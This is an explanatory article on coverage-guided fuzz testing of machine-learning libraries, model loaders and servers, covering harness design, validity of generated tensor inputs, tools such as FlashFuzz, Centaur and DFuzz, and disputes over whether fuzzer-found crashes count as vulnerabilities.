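# Fuzz testing of machine-learning frameworks and model file formats

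## What fuzzing is and what machine-learning software gives it to test

Fuzz testing, or fuzzing, tests software automatically. A program called a fuzzer generates a very large number of inputs, either from scratch or by altering existing ones, runs the software on each and checks for failures. Manès, Han and colleagues (2018), in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, trace the word to 1990, when Miller and colleagues used it for a program that fed random characters to other programs. Attackers now use fuzzing to look for weaknesses, and companies such as Adobe, Cisco, Google and Microsoft use it to find them first.

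Machine-learning software is a large target for fuzzing. It includes libraries for building and training models (PyTorch and TensorFlow are the best known), compilers that turn a model into fast code for a particular chip, programs that read stored models from disk, and servers that answer user requests. Much of it is written in C++, where one wrong assumption about an array's size can corrupt memory, and nearly every operation in this software depends on array sizes.

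### The fuzzing loop

Most modern fuzzers repeat one short loop, which *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) sets out in a few lines of pseudocode. The C function below, a very small parser, is enough to show how the loop works. It follows the toy example in the manual for LLVM's *libFuzzer*, a widely used fuzzer, and fails on any input that begins with "HI!".

```c
void parse(const uint8_t *b, size_t n) {
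    if (n > 0 && b[0] == 'H')
        if (n > 1 && b[1] == 'I')
            if (n > 2 && b[2] == '!')
                abort();   /* stands in for a bug */
}
```

1. The fuzzer takes an input from the corpus, its stored set of inputs. The starting members are the seeds. Here one arbitrary byte will do.
2. It mutates that input: it flips a bit, changes, inserts or deletes a byte, or splices two stored inputs together.
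3. It runs the harness, a small program that passes the bytes to the parser.
4. It records coverage. The compiler has placed counters in the parser's branches, and the fuzzer reads which of them moved.
5. It keeps the mutated input if the run reached code that no earlier run had reached, and otherwise discards it. The first input to start with "H" gets past the first comparison, so it joins the corpus.
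6. If the run failed, the fuzzer saves the input to a file, so that a developer can replay the failure. By default libFuzzer then stops, while AFL, another popular fuzzer, carries on looking for more.

A fuzzer guessing blindly would have to get three particular bytes right at once, a chance of 1 in 16.8 million per try. With coverage feedback, it can find them one at a time, each with a chance of 1 in 256 per try, because each correct byte opens a new branch and the fuzzer then builds on the input that opened it. In LLVM's sample run, libFuzzer reached new code on runs 144, 157, 1,345 and 1,696, and the last progress line before the crash report is for run 1,832. Coverage alone does not explain that speed, since libFuzzer by default also tracks the values a program compares and uses them to guide its mutations.

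This technique depends on the parser checking one byte at a time. Manès and colleagues describe a program that compares a whole 32-bit integer with 42. A random value has a 1 in 2^32 chance of matching, and every wrong value covers the same code, however close it is to 42, so coverage can't guide the fuzzer towards the match. Some fuzzers therefore split such comparisons into single-byte checks. File formats often begin with a fixed marker several bytes long, so a loader's first check can present this problem.

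### Harnesses, oracles and duplicate crashes

A libFuzzer harness is a single function that receives an array of bytes and its length. According to LLVM, it should tolerate any input, even if it is empty, huge or malformed. It should also run fast, never exit, and behave the same way whenever it receives the same bytes. If the tested code makes random choices, two nearly identical inputs can take different paths by chance, and the corpus fills with useless entries.

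A harness for a file parser can be simple, because a file is already a string of bytes. A mathematical function in PyTorch instead expects tensors, which are multi-dimensional arrays with an element type and a shape, so the harness must build them from the fuzzer's bytes. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs*, Qin, Naziri and colleagues (2025) show how to do this for `fmod`, which computes the remainder of a division element by element. The harness divides the first byte by 12, the number of element types it supports, and uses the remainder to select the type. In their example the byte is 19, so the remainder is 7, which stands for 32-bit floating-point numbers. The second byte sets the number of dimensions to two, the next eight bytes set their sizes to 3 and 4, and the bytes after that fill the twelve elements. If the fuzzer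 raises the first byte by one, the element type becomes an 8-bit integer, and the harness reads 12 bytes of content instead of 48. A one-byte mutation therefore produces a different but well-formed tensor, though the function may still reject it.

An oracle is the rule for deciding whether a run shows a bug. The simplest oracle reports a bug whenever the operating system ends a run with a fatal signal. libFuzzer adds limits on time and memory, by default 1,200 seconds and 2,048 megabytes. These rules miss many bugs. In an example from Manès and colleagues, a program writes past the end of a buffer and replaces a pointer with another valid address. It then runs to completion and returns a wrong result, so a fuzzer that checks only for crashes misses the bug.

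Sanitizers catch many such cases. A sanitizer is instrumentation, usually inserted by the compiler, that stops the program at the illegal operation. AddressSanitizer detects many accesses outside an object or to released memory, with an average slowdown of 73%. MemorySanitizer checks for uses of uninitialised memory, with a slowdown of about 150%. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer checks for various errors, including integer overflow and division by zero. None of them detects wrong numbers in a matrix product, which requires a different kind of oracle.

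A long fuzzing run can leave thousands of saved failures, many with the same cause, so fuzzers group the failures and keep one example from each group. This is called crash deduplication. A common method groups crashes by a hash of the last few function calls before the crash. AFL uses coverage instead, and treats a crash as new if it reached a branch that no earlier crash had reached, or missed a branch that every earlier crash had reached.

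Klees and colleagues tested how well this works by fuzzing cxxfilt, a small command-line tool, then applying its later patches and recording which crashes each one fixed. Nine patches fixed the crashes from all 57,142 inputs that AFL's rule had counted as unique. Hashing function calls overcounted less, with roughly 46 hashes per bug where AFL's rule might give 500 inputs, but about 16% of the hashes from one bug's crashes also matched crashes from another bug. In five cases, the only crash that revealed a bug shared a hash with a different bug, so deduplication would have discarded the only evidence of it. The number of "unique crashes" is therefore a poor guide to the number of bugs, much worse than the number of distinct fixes.

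### Kinds of fuzzer

Fuzzers differ in where their inputs come from. A mutation-based fuzzer alters existing inputs, as in the loop above. A generation-based fuzzer builds each input from a description of what the program expects, such as a grammar. In an example from Manès and colleagues, purely random bytes will practically never form a valid MP3 file, so a music player rejects them immediately and its deeper code goes untested. A valid file with a few altered bytes stays mostly valid and gets further into the program. A generator can produce well-formed files without any seeds, but someone must first write the description or find a way to infer it.

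Choosing good seeds is also hard. When Klees and colleagues ran AFLFast, a variant of AFL, on the tool nm, it found more than 1,000 crashing inputs from an empty seed but only 24 from a small non-empty one.

Fuzzers are also commonly classified by what they observe about the program. A black-box fuzzer observes only external behaviour, which in the simplest case means whether the program crashed. A white-box fuzzer analyses the program's logic. It typically treats the input as a set of unknowns, collects the conditions along one path through the code and uses a constraint solver to find values that satisfy them. This can solve the comparison with 42 at once, but it is slow because the fuzzer has to analyse every instruction. A greybox fuzzer collects partial information, usually coverage, that is quick to gather, which leaves more time to run inputs. The coverage-guided loop is greybox fuzzing.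 Greybox fuzzing came late to deep-learning libraries. Qin and colleagues described its use there as largely unexplored in 2025, although it had long since found bugs in operating systems, conventional compilers and network protocols.

### The layers of machine-learning software

Developers who use PyTorch normally write Python, but Python does little of the arithmetic. The Python interface checks the arguments and passes them to low-level code called kernels. Each kernel carries out one operation, such as matrix multiplication, on one kind of device. An operation usually has one kernel for the ordinary processor, written in C++, and another for the graphics processor (GPU). Debian, a Linux distribution, counts about 1.28 million lines of Python and 900,000 lines of C++ in its package of PyTorch 2.6.0.

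A graph compiler may sit between the two. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trace a small model through this process in *Deep Learning Library Testing*. The developer's program specifies a convolution, a reshape and a linear layer, which the framework records as a graph of operations. The compiler removes the redundant reshape and replaces the convolution with a matrix multiplication from an NVIDIA library. The GPU therefore runs a slightly different program from the one the developer wrote, and each rewriting step can introduce a mistake.

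Trained models also have to move between machines. A loader parses a model file and rebuilds the model in memory. A remote-procedure-call (RPC) interface lets one machine run part of the work on another. GGML, the tensor library beneath the program llama.cpp, can run nodes of the graph on different processors. *Root Cause*, a technical account of the library, explains how GGML's RPC server spreads these nodes over several backends. Finally, a server accepts requests from users and passes them to the model.

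| Layer | What an input is | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Python interface | A function call with tensors, numbers and options | The developer, in their own script |
| C++ kernels | Tensor types, shapes and values, plus settings of the operation | The developer; indirectly, whoever provides the data or the model |
| GPU kernels | The same, in the GPU's memory | As for C++ kernels |
| Graph compiler | A graph of operations | The developer, or the author of a downloaded model |
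| Model-file loader | A file | Anyone who can get a user to open it |
| RPC interface | Network messages that carry tensors and operations | The operator's other machines, and anyone else who can reach the port |
| Server | Requests with text, images or settings | Any user of the service |

### Which inputs cross a trust boundary

A trust boundary is a point where a program accepts data from someone its operator has no reason to trust. Model files from strangers and network messages cross such a boundary. An argument in the developer's own script usually does not, because anyone who can call the function can already run any code they like. The `fmod` harness described above led to a confirmed bug in which PyTorch crashed when the function received one particular large negative number as an argument. This crash is a nuisance in a research script, but if a web service passed its customers'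 numbers straight to `fmod`, any customer could bring the service down.

In their security policies, the projects define security issues narrowly. TensorFlow's maintainers treat a model as a program, so running an untrusted model amounts to running untrusted code. They consider memory corruption in an operator (a mathematical operation that the library offers) a security issue only if an attacker can reach and exploit it through a harmless, production-quality model. However, they say that compiling a model should be safe through the recommended entry points of XLA, a graph compiler, and they accept untrusted images in some formats, including PNG and GIF. PyTorch's maintainers also treat models as programs. Both projects reserve their distributed-computing features for internal networks, because the features accept connections from anywhere and execute what they receive without checks.

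llama.cpp runs language models on ordinary computers, and its developers tightened their definition in January 2026 by merging ngxson's *security* (2026), a change meant to narrow what counts as a vulnerability. llama.cpp's *Security Policy* now covers the core code and most of the server, but leaves out bugs in the server that merely cause a denial of service. TensorFlow's maintainers take a similar view of a model that brings down a whole server. A plain crash is a denial of service, so a good part of what a fuzzer turns up in these places will never count as a vulnerability, however real the bug.

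Users do not always respect such boundaries. llama.cpp's developers advise against exposing its server or its RPC backend to an untrusted network, yet Ollama, LM Studio and hundreds of smaller projects use the same code, according to the security company Cyera's *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*. Cyera reported ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp in 2026. Two of them affected the server and received severity scores of 9.2 out of 10, according to eSecurity Planet's *DEF CON 34*.

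The public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities does not follow the projects' rules consistently either. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46150 torch* (2025) records inconsistent results from a PyTorch pooling function after compilation, a fault that developers would ordinarily meet in their own code. Counting CVE entries is therefore a doubtful way to compare the safety of two libraries. A tester with limited time does better to start with the parts an attacker might reach. In *Python Fuzzing for Trustworthy Machine Learning Frameworks* (2024), Yegorov, Kobrin and colleagues analysed which parts of PyTorch, TensorFlow and related projects these were, wrote harnesses for them, and found three new bugs.

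### Testing the software and testing the model

Researchers also use "fuzzing" for the search for inputs on which a trained neural network behaves badly. One such input is an adversarial example, such as an image changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the network give the wrong answer. Some of the tools for this search use the coverage-guided loop but replace code coverage with neuron coverage, commonly the share of the network's units whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. They need the substitute because code coverage barely changes between inputs when, for example, an image classifier performs the same multiplications on a picture of a cat as on one of a lorry.

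Those tools test the model, not the code that runs it. A network can misread an altered road sign even when every kernel computes correctly, and the error then has to be fixed in the training or the data. A loader that writes past the end of a buffer has a fault in its code, however accurate the model is. Zhang and colleagues' survey of library testing likewise excludes the testing of models and of the programs that developers write on top of a library. Model testing is sometimes also called fuzzing. PyTorch's policy, for example, recommends "fuzzing for prompt injection", which means trying out texts that might lead a language model to disregard its instructions, and does not involve testing PyTorch's own code.

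The two kinds of failure can look identical to a user, because a kernel that returns slightly wrong numbers also produces bad predictions. Running the same model on a different device or library version often distinguishes them, because a faulty kernel's error tends to disappear while a weakness in the model tends to persist.

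## Generating valid inputs for library functions

PyTorch and TensorFlow each offer more than a thousand functions, and most of them restrict their arguments. A function may accept only some element types, only tensors with a certain number of dimensions (the tensor's rank), or only certain sizes along those dimensions (its shape). Often two arguments must also be compatible with each other. The library normally checks these conditions before it starts the kernel and raises an error if one fails. A fuzzer that picks arguments at random therefore mostly tests these checks and rarely reaches the kernel's arithmetic.

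The odds fall quickly even for a simple function such as PyTorch's `torch.bmm`, which multiplies two stacks of matrices. Both arguments must have three dimensions, both stacks must hold the same number of matrices, and the matrices in the first stack must have as many columns as those in the second have rows. A tensor of shape (10, 3, 4) fits one of shape (10, 4, 5) but not one of shape (10, 4). Suppose a fuzzer picks each rank from 1 to 6 and each size from 0 to 10, all with equal chances. The probability of a valid pair of shapes is

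1/6 × 1/6 × 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/4,356

or about 2.3 in 10,000. Molina, Naziri and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Deep Learning Library Testing with Machine Learning*, generated inputs within similar limits and got about 4 valid ones in 10,000.

The validity rate is the share of generated inputs that a function accepts without a validation error. Molina and colleagues tried random inputs on 183 functions and found an average rate of about 17%. Naziri, Kim and colleagues measured 13.9% on a larger set in *Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning* (2026). The rate varies widely between functions. In their sample, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and takes one tensor of almost any shape, accepted 66% of random inputs, while the least common multiple function accepted practically none.

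Under this definition, an input is valid if it passes the library's own checks. If a check is missing, a bad input counts as valid, which does no harm because the missing check is often the bug. An overly strict check is worse for the tester, because a fuzzer that learns from rejections will avoid inputs that should work.

TensorFlow's `Conv2D` performs two-dimensional convolution, the standard operation of image-recognition networks, and has constraints of nearly every kind. It slides a small filter over a batch of images. The image tensor must have four dimensions (batch, height, width and channels) and one of six element types. The strides, which set how far the filter moves at each step, must be a list of four numbers, and the first and last must be 1. The filter tensor must have four dimensions, and the size of the third must equal the number of channels in the images. A fuzzer that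 generates each argument separately can satisfy this last rule only by chance. For example, it might pair ordinary colour images, which have three channels, with a filter whose third dimension has size 4, which is a valid tensor but an invalid argument.

### Where earlier fuzzers found the rules

Neither library publishes its constraints in machine-readable form, so fuzzer developers have had to find them elsewhere. Qin and colleagues describe several attempts. FreeFuzz, one of the earliest, collects published code, runs it on an instrumented copy of the library and records the arguments of every call. It then builds new calls from the recorded types and values. The individual arguments are realistic, but FreeFuzz does not capture the relations between them. DeepREL extends the idea by reusing one function's inputs for other functions with similar signatures.

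DocTer extracts input constraints from documentation by looking for typical phrases about types, shapes and ranges. Naziri and colleagues show that it misses a rule for `torch.add`, which adds two tensors. The tensors can have different shapes if PyTorch can stretch one to match the other, which is called broadcasting. Counting from the last dimension, each pair of sizes must be equal, or one of them must be 1 or absent. Shapes (5, 3, 4, 1) and (3, 1, 1) are therefore compatible, while (3, 4) and (2, 4) are not. The documentation of `torch.add` mentions broadcasting, but the rule is on another page. DocTer extracted five constraints for this function, each about a single argument, and none captures the rule. Some rules are not documented at all. For example, the output padding in PyTorch's transposed convolution must be smaller than the stride, and users learn this from the error message.

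ACETest takes its constraints from the checks in the library's source code. It starts at each point where the code reports an error, works backwards to the arguments that a caller controls, and collects the conditions along the way. The constraint solver Z3 then finds arguments that pass the checks. This works well when the check is near the function's entrance, but the broadcasting check is several calls deep and inside a loop, so there are too many possible paths to analyse. On the 41 functions that Molina and colleagues used, ACETest's average validity rate was 29.1%. For three PyTorch functions, two of them simple bitwise operations, the library rejected all 5,000 of ACETest's inputs.

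PathFinder runs the function, records which branches each input took, and searches for a formula that fits these observations, so it doesn't have to analyse every path. The formula is approximate, but PathFinder corrects it with further runs. Naziri and colleagues found that PathFinder also fails to find a precise condition for broadcasting.

TitanFuzz (2023) generates inputs without explicit constraints. One language model writes short Python programs that call the function, and another rewrites parts of them to produce variants. Language models are trained on a great deal of PyTorch code, so they can usually write valid arguments for a function such as a convolution. However, they are slow, and a fuzzer that queries one for every new input generates far fewer inputs than one that only flips bytes.

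### FlashFuzz and its harnesses

FlashFuzz (Qin et al., 2025) uses a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.0, once per function, before fuzzing starts. The model writes a C++ harness that turns arbitrary bytes into arguments the function accepts. libFuzzer then runs the harness at full speed without the model.

1. FlashFuzz assembles a prompt from the function's name, its documentation, a harness template, a set of helper functions and a list of requirements.
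2. The model writes the harness. The template supplies the setup and error handling, and the helpers convert bytes into an element type, a rank, a shape and finally a tensor. The model may adapt them. For TensorFlow's arc cosine, it changed the type selector so that it chooses only among the types in the documentation.
3. FlashFuzz compiles the result and checks that it calls the intended function. If either test fails, it adds a description of the problem to the prompt and asks again, up to a fixed number of attempts.
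4. libFuzzer mutates inputs under coverage guidance. FlashFuzz leaves out of the corpus any input that made the function raise an exception, since it was probably invalid.
5. A person tries to reproduce each suspected bug through the Python interface and reports it only if that succeeds.

The byte layout matters a good deal. The `fmod` harness described above assigns these roles to the first 58 bytes of its example input:

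| Bytes | Content | How the harness reads it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0x13, or 19 | Remainder after division by 12 | 7, which stands for 32-bit floating point |
| 1 | 0x0A, or 10 | Remainder after division by 4 | Rank 2 |
| 2–9 | Two four-byte numbers | Remainder after division by 16 | Shape (3, 4) |
| 10–57 | 48 bytes | 12 elements of 4 bytes each | The tensor's contents |

If the fuzzer changes the second byte from 0x0A to 0x0B, the remainder becomes 3, so the harness reads a third size from the four bytes that had held the first element. In the paper's example this size is 2. The shape becomes (3, 4, 2), and the tensor needs 24 elements and 96 bytes of content instead of 48. Every element also comes from a different place in the input. A change to the first byte affects the element type but not the shape, and a change further along alters a single number. libFuzzer can therefore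 make both large and small changes to the tensor with ordinary byte mutations, without having to distinguish between them.

Taking remainders also ensures that every byte value selects a valid type. If only 12 of the 256 possible values did, about 95% of random first bytes would cause an error. However, the fuzzer controls little of a large tensor's contents, because FlashFuzz limits inputs to 128 bytes and fills any missing elements with 1. A floating-point tensor of shape (15, 15, 15) has 3,375 elements, of which the fuzzer can supply at most 28.

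Convolution needs more than remainders. In simplified form, the model's harness for `Conv2D` chooses the arguments like this, with `byte()` and `size()` reading the next value from the fuzzer's input:

```python
dtype   = SIX_TYPES[byte() % 6]                # map into the allowed range
images  = [size(), size(), size(), size()]     # always four dimensions
filters = [size(), size(), images[3], size()]  # copy the number of channels
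strides = [1, size(), size(), 1]               # first and last are fixed
```

The third line handles the relation that random generation rarely satisfies. The harness reads the number of channels once, for the images, and copies it into the filter's shape so that the two match.

Qin and colleagues counted 1,576 PyTorch functions and 1,452 TensorFlow operators as suitable targets. FlashFuzz produced working harnesses for 1,151 of the PyTorch functions (73%) and 662 of the TensorFlow operators (46%). Most failures were harnesses that did not compile or link. In 115 cases, the model wrote a harness that called a function other than the one specified in its instructions, or one that did not exist.

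### How FlashFuzz compares with the earlier tools

The comparison tested FlashFuzz against each of ACETest, PathFinder and TitanFuzz, with ten minutes per function and only the functions that both tools support. Each cell below shows the earlier tool's figure followed by FlashFuzz's.

| Library | Earlier tool | Shared functions | Inputs (millions) | Validity rate | Distinct crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
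| PyTorch | ACETest | 284 | 9.3 / 158.0 | 53.1% / 66.4% | 0 / 5 |
| PyTorch | PathFinder | 529 | 58.3 / 270.1 | 61.9% / 63.0% | 0 / 5 |
| PyTorch | TitanFuzz | 469 | 0.2 / 244.4 | 61.2% / 65.8% | 1 / 17 |
| TensorFlow | ACETest | 519 | 38.5 / 39.0 | 38.6% / 95.2% | 3 / 21 |
| TensorFlow | PathFinder | 478 | 20.4 / 34.7 | 17.7% / 94.8% | 5 / 16 |
| TensorFlow | TitanFuzz | 643 | 0.1 / 59.3 | 54.2% / 92.1% | 13 / 25 |

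On PyTorch, FlashFuzz's advantage came mainly from running between 4.6 and 1,182 times as many inputs as its rivals, since its inputs were only slightly more likely to be valid. On TensorFlow, the validity rate itself rose, but some of that rise may be an artefact, because TensorFlow does some of its checking only in Python. FlashFuzz calls the C++ code directly, so it can count inputs as valid that the Python checks would reject. Some of its suspected bugs did disappear when the researchers tried them from Python.

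Qin and colleagues also report that FlashFuzz covered between 101% and 213% more branches of the kernel code than the earlier tools. That range can't describe every comparison, because they describe the difference from TitanFuzz on TensorFlow as marginal throughout and the difference from ACETest as marginal after three minutes. The crash counts are better evidence for FlashFuzz, since it found more crashes in all six comparisons. But the earlier tools found some crashes that FlashFuzz missed, including 12 of TitanFuzz's 13 on TensorFlow, so a tester who wants to find as many bugs as possible has a reason to run them as well.

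To find new bugs, the researchers then fuzzed each function for eight hours in PyTorch 2.7.0 and TensorFlow 2.19.0, the latest releases at the time. They sent 47 reports. Developers confirmed 41 and rejected four, one was a duplicate, and one was still undecided. The paper counts the confirmed and undecided reports as 42 new bugs, 20 in PyTorch and 22 in TensorFlow. Developers had fixed eight by publication. Fourteen of the 42 were inconsistencies between CPU and GPU, which FlashFuzz detects by running the same input on both. Most of the others were crashes.

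In one of the PyTorch bugs, a small, valid input makes `torch.combinations` run out of memory. The function lists all selections of a given length from a set of elements. With 11 elements, length 10 and repetition allowed, there are 184,756 selections, but the kernel first tries to build all 11^10 (about 26 billion) ordered sequences before discarding the surplus. A stricter check on the arguments would only hide the problem, so a proper fix has to avoid building the full list. Other users later reported similar trouble with the function.

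The researchers conclude from these results that coverage-guided fuzzing should be a standard point of comparison for any new tool that tests library functions. The evidence is good for PyTorch and for crashes, but weaker for coverage on TensorFlow. They tested only two libraries, and the quality of the harnesses depends on how well a language model interprets the documentation. They also left several improvements untried, such as mutations designed for tensors. The harnesses cost little to produce, but after each crash a person spent between 10 and 30 minutes checking whether the failure was new, translating its bytes into a Python call and reducing it to a small example.

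### When higher validity helps

An experiment in the same paper suggests that the validity rate should not be the goal. Qin and colleagues took 100 functions from each library and removed parts of the prompt to see what each part contributed.

| Prompt | PyTorch: validity / branches / crashes | TensorFlow: validity / branches / crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 64.8% / 2,501 / 2 | 92.9% / 1,336 / 9 |
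| Without documentation | 34.4% / 1,985 / 2 | 61.5% / 593 / 9 |
| Without helper functions | 77.0% / 1,140 / 0 | 76.0% / 581 / 0 |
| Without either | 23.7% / 420 / 0 | 53.6% / 356 / 1 |

Without the helper functions, PyTorch's validity rate rose by 12 percentage points, but coverage fell by more than half and neither crash was found. The model probably wrote harnesses that produced only a narrow range of safe tensors when it had to build them itself. A harness that always passes the same 2 × 2 matrix would have a validity rate of 100% but find almost no bugs.

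Naziri and colleagues' Centaur, from January 2026, comes close to the maximum validity rate with a more careful method. A language model proposes rules in a small formal language, about 93 per function within a minute. For example, a rule might require that an argument *d* naming a dimension of a rank-*n* tensor satisfy −*n* ≤ *d* ≤ *n* − 1. Centaur keeps only the rules that all its known valid inputs obey. It then removes the surviving rules one at a time, generates new inputs without each, and permanently discards any rule whose removal doesn't lower the validity rate. Centaur passes the remaining rules to the Z3 solver.

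Solvers tend to repeat the same solution or return values at the edge of what the rules allow, so Centaur excludes some earlier solutions and directs the solver to a randomly chosen range each time. It can then generate many different tensors from each solution.

Naziri and colleagues wrote out 67 constraints by hand for 30 functions, and Centaur recovered 63 of them. Of the 168 rules it produced, 158 were correct. Of the inputs it generated, 98.2% were valid for PyTorch and 99.2% for TensorFlow. Yet they found no statistically significant difference in coverage between Centaur and either ACETest or TitanFuzz, both of which generate far more invalid inputs. In a longer run of ten minutes per function, TitanFuzz achieved higher coverage than Centaur on TensorFlow. TitanFuzz's language model seems to have learned some layout preferences of the processor-specific kernels, such as aligning the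 channels of 8-bit data to 16 bytes. Inputs that follow these preferences reach the optimised code, but Centaur's rules leave them out because they describe only what the function accepts.

Centaur found 26 new bugs, 18 of them confirmed. In one, a PyTorch function that rearranges channels in groups crashed when the number of groups was larger than the number of channels. The documentation does not rule out this case, and apparently the code did not check for it.

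Filtering out inputs predicted to be invalid takes time and can discard inputs that would have exposed bugs. Molina and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict from tensor shapes and other arguments whether a function would accept an input, and used them to filter ACETest's inputs before they reached the library. The average validity rate rose from 29.1% to 60.7%, but the number of valid inputs per second fell from 58.3 to 42 because the classifiers took time to run and rejected some valid inputs. They increased this number only for functions on which ACETest did poorly, from 13.4 to 17.9. For TensorFlow's `SeluGrad`, the validity rate rose from 2.4% to 68.4%, but the number of valid inputs fell from 124 to 115.

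The researchers also tested their classifiers on inputs that had triggered 22 known bugs. The classifiers accepted 16 and would have discarded the other six before they reached the library. Classifiers with more valid examples in their training data did better, up to 100% where at least 30% of the examples were valid. But valid examples are scarce for functions with complicated constraints, and the researchers could not train a classifier at all for 18 further bugs.

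Validity rates from separate studies are not comparable. Qin and colleagues measured a rate of 38.6% for ACETest on TensorFlow, while Naziri and colleagues, who used different functions and a shorter time limit, measured 57.9%.

### Unusual inputs and past bugs

Valid inputs are often too ordinary to expose bugs, so some tools look for inputs that a function accepts but that its programmer may have overlooked. Past bugs can guide this search. IvySyn, a fuzzer for the C++ layer, uses dozens of mutations derived from a manual analysis of 240 CVE entries. *Large Language Models are Edge-Case Fuzzers* (2023) introduced FuzzGPT, which shows a language model earlier programs that exposed bugs, or trains it on them, and asks it for similar new programs. FuzzGPT found 76 bugs in PyTorch and TensorFlow, 49 of which developers had confirmed as new.

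Old bug reports cover some functions heavily and others not at all, and much of the code in them is unrelated to the failure. In *Your Fix Is My Exploit*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore start from the checks that developers have already written, each of which records a case that somebody once thought dangerous. For example, PyTorch's in-place absolute-value function rejects tensors of complex numbers. The researchers passed a complex tensor to `torch.all`, which takes the same kind of argument, and found a previously unknown bug.

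Their tool, DFuzz, automates this transfer. It uses a language model to describe the edge case behind each check in general terms, such as "the tensor is complex", without variable names. DFuzz then tries the case on every function with a matching argument type. In a trial on 73 checks, GPT-3.5 described 70 of the edge cases correctly. One mistake came from a misleading PyTorch error message. DFuzz found 37 bugs, and cases taken from PyTorch alone exposed 27 in TensorFlow. Twenty-four of the 37 were present in older versions that TitanFuzz, FuzzGPT and IvySyn had tested, so the transferred cases evidently expose bugs that those tools miss.

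More recent tools give the language model additional information. *May the Feedback Be with You!* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes FUEL, which uses one model to summarise coverage data, bug reports and error logs, and a second to write new tests from the summary. FUEL detected 104 previously unknown bugs, of which developers confirmed 93 and fixed 53. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) describes TransFuzz, which reuses the pattern that caused an old bug and a way of recognising the failure. It searches for functions that do similar work, not merely ones with similar arguments, and found 79 new bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and Huawei's MindSpore. These totals can't be used to rank the tools, because the researchers tested different versions for different lengths of time.

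### Is a crash from an absurd argument a security flaw?

Many of these bugs appear only with arguments that no one would choose. FlashFuzz crashed a TensorFlow training operator by passing it values above 10^30. This is a bug because the library should have returned an error. Maintainers and the people who report such crashes disagree about whether it is also a vulnerability.

The maintainers argue in their security policies that anyone who can choose an operator's arguments already controls the program. In TensorFlow's security guide, they therefore ask anyone who reports memory corruption to demonstrate an exploit against one of Alphabet's published models and to explain who could carry it out and what they would gain. TensorFlow's default mode also skips some shape checks, and the maintainers consider the security impact low because an attacker would need control of the model.

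TensorFlow's maintainers have sometimes treated crashes as security vulnerabilities. Their 2022 advisories include an integer overflow that caused a crash in one operator and failed assertions that caused a denial of service in others.

PyTorch's security policy, in the version shipped with release 2.6.0, has no explicit rule for invalid arguments, and vulnerability databases handle them differently. One example is a crash in a max-pooling function, which shrinks an image by keeping the largest value in each small region. NVD's *CVE-2025-2953 Detail*, in the US government's vulnerability database, marks the entry as "Disputed" and refers to PyTorch's policy. OSV, a database that collects entries from several sources, holds two versions of it. *PYSEC-2025-191* (2025) rates the flaw 5.5 out of 10, and *GHSA-3749-ghw9-m3mg* (2025) rates it 3.3. Both describe a local attacker with some privileges,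 and the scores differ only because the first rates the loss of availability as high and the second rates it as low.

OSV's entry *PYSEC-2025-204* (2025) is harder to defend. It gives a score of 7.5, or "high", to "unexpected behavior" that occurs when a program uses two PyTorch functions together, one that rotates a tensor and one that generates random numbers. The score assumes an attacker with network access and no privileges, but the entry does not explain how such an attacker could choose which functions the program uses.

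The best reply to the maintainers comes from cases in which the attacker supplies only data. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3182* describes a TensorFlow model with a single transposed-convolution layer, a common component of neural networks. The model works normally until it receives a tensor with a size of zero in one dimension, which crashes the process. If a cloud service passes its users' tensors to such a layer, one request may be enough to stop the service. The practical risk depends on the service, since one that resizes every image to a fixed shape would never pass on an empty tensor. TensorFlow's developers patched the flaw in versions 2.12.0 and 2.11.1.

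Python's *Security policy* has a more general rule that handles both kinds of case fairly well. It counts a crash or a hang as a vulnerability only if data of a reasonable size can cause it and the attacker gains something they did not have before. Researchers who crash their own scripts gain nothing new, but a stranger who can stop someone else's service with an empty image does. Even the `torch.combinations` bug could qualify if a service let its users choose the elements and the length. A CVE entry for the library cannot easily describe such differences between the programs that use it.

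The reports take up developers' time. PyTorch's *Criteria of success*, a set of targets for its compiler, excludes issues labeled "topic: fuzzer" from the bug count, along with several other categories. In *Progressive bug finding in the open-source of Deep Learning*, a fuzzing researcher who writes as ganler warns that testers who flood a project with reports risk being blocked, and advises them to reduce each failure to a minimal example first. For a suspected vulnerability, it also helps to show that changing only the input can crash an ordinary model, because the maintainers' main objection then no longer applies.

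## Recognising a wrong result

A crash is the easiest failure for a fuzzer to recognise, but numerical software often fails without crashing. A kernel can return wrong numbers or write to another tensor's memory while the program keeps running. The user may notice only a slightly less accurate model.

A crash is not always a bug. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021) warns that its linear-algebra functions may return non-finite values, raise an exception or crash if their input contains infinity or NaN ("not a number", the result of undefined operations such as 0/0), because the external libraries they use have no guaranteed behaviour for such inputs. A fuzzer that passes infinities to these functions can find crashes that the documentation already covers.

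The table lists the main oracles, roughly from weakest to strongest. The later ones detect subtler errors, but their reports are harder to interpret.

| Oracle | What it recognises | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Crash or failed assertion | The program stops | Any error after which the program continues |
| CPU sanitizer | Illegal operations in CPU code | GPU kernels; wrong numbers |
| GPU memory checker | Illegal memory access in GPU kernels | Wrong numbers |
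| Comparison of devices or libraries | Results that differ | Mistakes that both sides share |
| Gradient check | A derivative that does not fit its function | Mistakes in the function itself |
| Metamorphic relation | Results that break a known rule | Mistakes that happen to obey the rule |

### Illegal memory access

AddressSanitizer and similar tools check only CPU code. For GPU kernels, NVIDIA offers compute-sanitizer, which reports illegal memory accesses by GPU threads. These errors matter for security as well as accuracy, because GPUs do not stop a program from writing to the memory that holds its instructions, so a stray write could alter the kernel itself.

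Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Fuzz*, combined compute-sanitizer with a search for unusual operator settings. Their fuzzer describes each operator by formulas. For a convolution, the main one gives the height of the output:

H_out = (H_in + 2P − D(K − 1) − 1) / S + 1

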